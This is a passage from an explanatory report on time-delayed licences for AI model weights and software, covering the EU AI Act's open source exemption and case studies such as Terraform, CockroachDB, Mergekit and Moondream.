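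Offering OpenMDW beside Apache 2.0 on the Change Date would be most useful for releases that include datasets, which Apache 2.0 fits less well. But a developer cannot use OpenMDW to give permission on behalf of other people, such as authors whose books the developer used in training. OpenMDW also contains no hosting restriction, so it doesn't help a developer worried about enforcing one.

### What the change means under the EU AI Act

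A model's legal status can change along with its licence. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that place new general-purpose AI models on the European market. It relaxes some of those duties for models under a free and open source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute them. To qualify, the developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

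Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence is too restrictive to qualify if it limits a model to research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, restricts companies above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. By that standard, MiniMax's licence for M2.7 and Moonshot's for Kimi K3 would fail. The BSL and the FSL would also fail during the protected period, because competing hosts need separate permission.

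Saltmarsh AI's Tern 2, whose licence restricts hosting until 1 March 2028, would move from one category to the other. Assuming it counts as a general-purpose model, the obligations attached to it would be as follows.

| Duty under the AI Act | Before 1 March 2028, under the BSL | From 1 March 2028, under Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No |
| Give technical information to businesses that build on the model | Yes | No |
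| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the company is based elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |

None of the relief applies if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training the model took more than 10^25 basic calculations. Developers of the largest models would therefore keep all their duties after the licence changed.

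The Act's wording could still complicate the move, because it refers to models "released under" an open source licence and Tern 2 came out under the BSL. Saltmarsh AI could strengthen its position by republishing the weights with the Apache text on the Change Date. The exemption is also not meant for models that a company monetises. Selling an optional hosted service alongside a free download should be acceptable, but making users buy support to get the weights would not be.

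The exemption is worth less to Saltmarsh AI than to a developer that uses Apache 2.0 from the first day. By March 2028, Saltmarsh will already have written the technical documentation and appointed any representative it needed, so the exemption would save it only the cost of maintaining them. The EU rules therefore slightly favour immediate open release over a one-year delay.

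## When developers change or drop the schedule

A Change Date covers one release and does not oblige the developer to use the same terms for the next. Saltmarsh AI could put Tern 2 under a one-year BSL and then publish its successor with a permanent restriction, or not publish it at all. Tern 2 would still become free on 1 March 2028. But anyone who planned to move to each new model would depend on the company's later decisions, and several companies have already changed their minds.

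### Terraform and OpenTofu

HashiCorp released Terraform in 2014 under the Mozilla Public License (MPL), an open source licence. On 10 August 2023 it announced that future releases of its products would use the BSL, although nearly all its libraries would stay under the MPL. It said it spent tens of millions of dollars a year on open source development, while some vendors used the results commercially "without providing material contributions back". Competing vendors would lose access to new releases, including bug fixes and security patches.

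The change did not affect versions that HashiCorp had already published, so anybody could take the last MPL version and develop it separately. In a manifesto, the group behind OpenTofu complained that HashiCorp had given little or no notice and that its Additional Use Grant was vague. A company that did not compete with HashiCorp might become a competitor if either launched a new product. HashiCorp might also reinterpret "competitive" or change the licence again. HashiCorp had not replied by 25 August, so the group announced a fork, with pledges of help from more than 100 companies.

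The BSL's delay did little to answer these complaints. Each BSL version of Terraform changes to the MPL four years after release, so the first cannot change before August 2027. A vendor whose product depended on Terraform could not wait that long. The manifesto does not mention the delay. The founders wanted a guarantee about future versions, so they placed the fork with the Linux Foundation, where no single company controls the licence.

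Both projects are still active. OpenTofu joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, at its entry level in April 2025, according to CNCF's *OpenTofu* page. Almost all of Terraform's contributors had been HashiCorp employees, so OpenTofu, the fork, had to recruit its own. Foster and Germonprez (2026), in *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source*, count more than 30 people and over 10 companies as contributors in its first year. Five companies intend to support OpenTofu with nineteen full-time developers for at least five years, according to heise online's *Terraform competitor OpenTofu joins the CNCF in sandbox status*. Version 1.13 came out in September 2026, according to Linuxiac's *OpenTofu 1.13 IaC Tool Brings Windows ARM64 Support, Smarter Planning* (2026).

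IBM has since bought HashiCorp and continues to develop Terraform. *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era* (Chen, 2026) announced new features for AI agents that manage infrastructure. HashiCorp seems to have kept most of its users. In a 2025 survey of about 3,000 people, The Pragmatic Engineer found little sign that OpenTofu had persuaded many developers to drop Terraform. However, HashiCorp's competitors now have a product that it cannot restrict.

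### CockroachDB's permanent licence

Cockroach Labs dropped its schedule. It had moved CockroachDB from Apache 2.0 to the BSL in 2019, with a three-year delay before each version became open source. In August 2024 it announced that version 24.3 and later versions would come under a commercial licence with no date for becoming open source, although anyone could still read the code.

Under the new terms, which took effect on 18 November 2024, a business can use the database for free only if its whole group earns less than $10 million a year. It must also renew the licence annually and let the software send usage data to Cockroach Labs. If the data stops for seven days, the software limits the database to five open transactions at once. Government bodies do not qualify for the free licence.

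The BSL had restricted only companies that sold CockroachDB as a service, but Cockroach Labs' main problem was large businesses using the free version. The company's *Evolving our self-hosted offering and license model* (2024) explains that more and more of them were choosing it over the paid one. In Runtime's *The once and future CockroachDB*, the chief executive, Spencer Kimball, said that each version had become more reliable, so customers could "get away with not having support". A longer delay would not have helped, because the licence allowed these customers to use the database from the first day.

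#### What happened to the older versions

Once Cockroach Labs had published a release under the BSL, nobody could change the licence to stop the code becoming open source, as the company's old licensing page had assured users. Version 23.1 was due to become Apache 2.0 on 16 May 2026. The last BSL series, 24.2, came out before November 2024, so it should follow before November 2027. Later versions have no conversion date.

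The promise did not cover new patches for old versions. After the change, Cockroach Labs released patches for versions 23.1 to 24.2 under the new licence, apparently starting with 23.1.29. Someone using 23.1.28 therefore had a conversion date but would lose it by installing the next patch. Users who upgraded this way had 30 days before the company slowed their databases. The company had been more generous in 2019, when it kept version 19.1 and its future patches under Apache 2.0.

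This is why Oxide, the server maker that relied on the conversion, decided not to upgrade past version 22.2. Oxide could not accept the free licence, partly because some of its customers keep their machines disconnected from outside networks and so cannot send usage data.

#### Why no community fork appeared

Runtime saw no sign that Oxide would lead a fork like OpenTofu, and Oxide planned to maintain a copy for its own needs without accepting outside contributions. The delay may be one reason. When Cockroach Labs announced the change, the newest version that had become Apache 2.0 was 21.1, more than three years old. Cockroach Labs warned that the BSL would also apply to any project built on newer BSL code. OpenTofu's founders, by contrast, could start from a recent version under an open source licence.

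Riehle, a computer scientist who studies commercial open source, had warned that if a vendor stops offering free use of source-available software, users who don't want to pay are left with an ageing version and a licence that makes a community fork hard to build. Riehle noted that licences such as the FSL include a delayed open source clause to ease this fear. The CockroachDB case suggests that the clause helps, but that the open code available for a fork will be about as old as the delay is long. A one-year delay would therefore give users a much better way out than a four-year one.

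Forking a model is also harder than forking software, because people with only the weights can fine-tune them but usually lack the training data and money to train a successor. OpenTofu's developers had Terraform's source code, so they could build the next version themselves.

### Mergekit's return to open source

On 31 October 2025, Arcee AI dropped the BSL for its Mergekit library and returned to version 3 of the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). It had adopted the BSL partly so that it could publish more advanced merging techniques, which it had kept in a private copy of the library. The LGPL is an open source licence that lets companies use the library in closed products but requires them to share changes to the library itself when they distribute it.

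Arcee AI found that engineering teams had to send the BSL to their lawyers, start-ups hesitated, and contributors wondered whether their patches would cause them trouble later. The company had also released its AFM-4.5B model under Apache 2.0, so its tool had stricter terms than its model. These are good reasons to drop the BSL, but Arcee AI published no adoption figures, so it is hard to tell how many users it lost because of the licence.

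The older BSL releases remain available, and the announcement doesn't put them under the LGPL. Their conversion dates hardly matter now, because anyone can use a newer version under the LGPL immediately. Relaxing a licence early does little harm to users who were waiting for the scheduled date.

### Three licences for Moondream

M87 Labs released Moondream 2 under Apache 2.0 and Moondream 3 Preview under the BSL. It released Moondream 3.1 on 7 July 2026 under its own licence, which permanently restricts hosting but is broader than the BSL in most other respects.

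| | Moondream 3 Preview | Moondream 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid software that includes the weights and competes with M87 Labs' paid versions | Needs an agreement | Allowed, unless it is a general hosting service |
| Paid hosting for general use | Needs an agreement | Needs an agreement |
| Free hosting for general use | Allowed | Needs an agreement, except for non-commercial demonstrations |
| After a breach | Rights end immediately | User can regain them by fixing a first breach within 30 days of notice |
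| Patents | Not mentioned | Express permission |
| End of the restrictions | Two years after release | None |

Most businesses are better off under the newer terms, because they can build a competing product without worrying about overlap with M87 Labs' own. But a host that wants to offer 3.1 now needs M87 Labs' consent for as long as the model is useful. Under the Preview's two-year term, it could have started without consent in July 2028. The company adapted the hosting clause from the Elastic License 2.0, a source-available software licence, so that lawyers would recognise it.

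The licence for 3.1 protects users from later changes to that model's terms. Moondream may publish new versions of the licence, but each release keeps the version it came with. On its model page, Moondream (2026) also promises that every revision will remain unchanged and available to download indefinitely. These commitments cover only models that already exist, so M87 Labs can still choose a fourth licence for its next model.

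### Relaxations that nobody had scheduled

Developers have also relaxed their terms without having promised to. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but prohibited certain uses. It used the MIT licence for R1 the following month and for an updated V3 in March 2025.

Dolma is a collection of about three trillion tokens of text for training language models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published it in August 2023 under a licence that restricted use according to risk. In April 2024 the institute moved the same dataset to ODC-BY, an open licence for databases that mainly requires users to give credit.

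Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, tightened its licence terms and then loosened them. The first versions, in 2022, allowed commercial use but banned certain harmful uses. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, in June 2024, required commercial users to get a separate licence. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, temporarily banned the model because of doubts about the terms. In July Stability AI allowed free commercial use by anyone earning less than $1 million a year, but the model did not become open source and the revenue limit had no end date.

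Elastic moved its search software, Elasticsearch, to more restrictive terms in February 2021, and Amazon created a fork called OpenSearch. Elastic added the AGPL, an open source licence, as an option in August 2024, but the fork continued and joined the Linux Foundation the next month. By the time a company returns to an open source licence, a fork may have its own contributors and customers.

### What an advance promise gave users

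Some unscheduled changes came sooner than a typical schedule would have allowed.

| Work | Restrictions began | Open source or open data licence | Wait | Date known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | August 2023 | April 2024 | 8 months | No |
| Redis | March 2024 | May 2025 | 14 months | No |
| Elasticsearch | February 2021 | August 2024 | 3.5 years | No |
| MongoDB, a database | October 2018 | No sign of one | More than 8 years | No |
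| Moondream 3 Preview | September 2025 | September 2027 | 2 years | Yes |
| CockroachDB 22.1 | May 2022 | May 2025 | 3 years | Yes |
| First BSL release of Terraform | 2023 | 2027 | 4 years | Yes |

The table makes unscheduled change look better than it is, because companies that never relax their terms attract less attention than those that do. Dolma and Redis were also under strong pressure from users who had alternatives. A developer with a popular product and few rivals, such as MongoDB, may never face that pressure.

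An unscheduled change may also apply only to new versions. When Redis opened version 8, people using version 7.4 had to upgrade to benefit. This is acceptable for a database, because the new version does the same job. A new model can behave quite differently from the old one, so a hospital that has tested one model gains little from a better licence on the next. Users who asked MiniMax to extend M3's licence to M2.7 wanted better terms for a model they already had. A schedule in the licence provides those terms because it applies to the same weights.

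A schedule also helps users plan, as it helped Oxide choose which version of CockroachDB to keep. If Cockroach Labs had used a permanent restriction from 2019, Oxide could have kept using its version, but always on the company's original terms.

The advance promise did not protect users from stricter terms on new releases or patches. A public statement is an even weaker safeguard, and people are still waiting for the Grok 3 weights promised in one.

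### Warning signs for users

Foster and Germonprez advise organisations to be careful with projects that require contributor licence agreements. These agreements often give a company enough rights over outsiders' work to change the licence by itself. According to Schoen and colleagues, HashiCorp had used one since at least 2019, four years before it changed Terraform's licence. Such agreements are a less useful warning sign for AI models, because a developer normally trains the weights alone and needs nobody's permission to change the terms of the next release.

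Financial trouble is a better sign that a developer may change or drop the schedule. Users should ask how the developer will pay for its next model, and whether its free version is so good that large customers have no reason to buy the paid one. Cockroach Labs had that problem, even though its licence kept hosting companies away.

In *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), a study of Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis, Foster and Germonprez found that companies used accusations of free riding to justify changing their licences without consulting anyone else. A developer that starts complaining about companies that host its models may be preparing to restrict them, although some developers only want hosts to do a better job.

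A new owner can delay or restrict access to software without changing its licence. After the software company Perforce bought Puppet, a tool for managing computers, it released code to the public more slowly. The open source version fell several releases behind the commercial one, and users created a fork called OpenVox in January 2025. Broadcom left Bitnami's source code under Apache 2.0 but began charging for updated, ready-to-run copies. A model developer could similarly open the weights on time but reserve the software that runs them efficiently for paying customers.

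Such restrictions can help a project survive. In February 2024 Buoyant reserved its ready-made stable versions of Linkerd, a networking tool, for customers. By October it had doubled its recurring revenue and become profitable, and it used some of the money to hire more people for the open source project. Users should therefore compare a stricter licence with what might happen if the developer ran out of money.

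Developers can also take the files down. *Rocky Linux Rescues OpenRadioss From Siemens' Dumpster* (Hall, 2026) describes a fork of OpenRadioss, a simulation program whose code Siemens had taken down. Although the program had been open source, contributors were still restoring missing components in October.

Checking a developer's past licences is probably the easiest way to judge whether it will keep using a release schedule. M87 Labs has moved from an open source licence to a temporary restriction, on a release labelled a preview, and then to a permanent restriction. Its next licence could be looser, but it would be unwise to count on the Preview's two-year term returning.

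### Commitments that cover future versions

A developer can extend its promise to later releases. The cheapest commitment covers corrections to a model that is already out. Saltmarsh AI could go further and publish a promise about its other models too:

> Corrected copies of the Tern 2 weights have the same Change Date as the original. If the Licensor or an affiliate publishes the weights of another general-purpose language model before 1 March 2030, it will use an open source licence, or this licence with a Change Date no more than twelve months after publication. The Licensor may withdraw this promise by public notice, but the withdrawal will not affect models whose weights it publishes within twelve months of the notice.

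The first sentence places almost no burden on Saltmarsh AI, and it would have helped CockroachDB's users, who had to choose between a security fix and a conversion date.

The promise about other models could cost the company more. If revenue from a later model halved every twelve months, rather than every six as the company expected, restricting hosts for one year instead of two would expose another quarter of the model's lifetime revenue to competition.

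The notice period limits that cost and still gives customers time to prepare. HashiCorp's critics complained that they had almost no warning, while Cockroach Labs gave about three months. Twelve months is long enough for many businesses to test a replacement, but a company in financial trouble may not be able to wait that long.

Saltmarsh AI could also avoid the promise by keeping its next model closed, because the clause applies only when it publishes weights. To prevent this, it would have to promise to publish as well, as Qt's owners did for their free edition. Saltmarsh would then lose much of its control over the business, and the promise would need an exception for dangerous models, like the one for Tern 3.

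Customers may also find the promise hard to enforce. Someone who downloads Tern 2 for free has paid nothing for a commitment about other models, so a court might not treat that commitment as a contract. A customer that depends on the models, such as a device maker, could ask for the same terms in a paid agreement, which would give it a clearer claim if Saltmarsh AI broke its promise.

Handing a project to a foundation offers stronger protection. Linkerd belonged to one, however, and Buoyant could still restrict the stable versions because it employed all the maintainers. A foundation could hold the rights to an AI developer's published weights and prevent a later owner from changing their terms, but it could not guarantee the next model unless somebody paid to train it. OpenTofu's backers can maintain their project with nineteen developers, but the successor to a leading AI model would need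 far more money, and whoever provided it would probably want a say in the licence.
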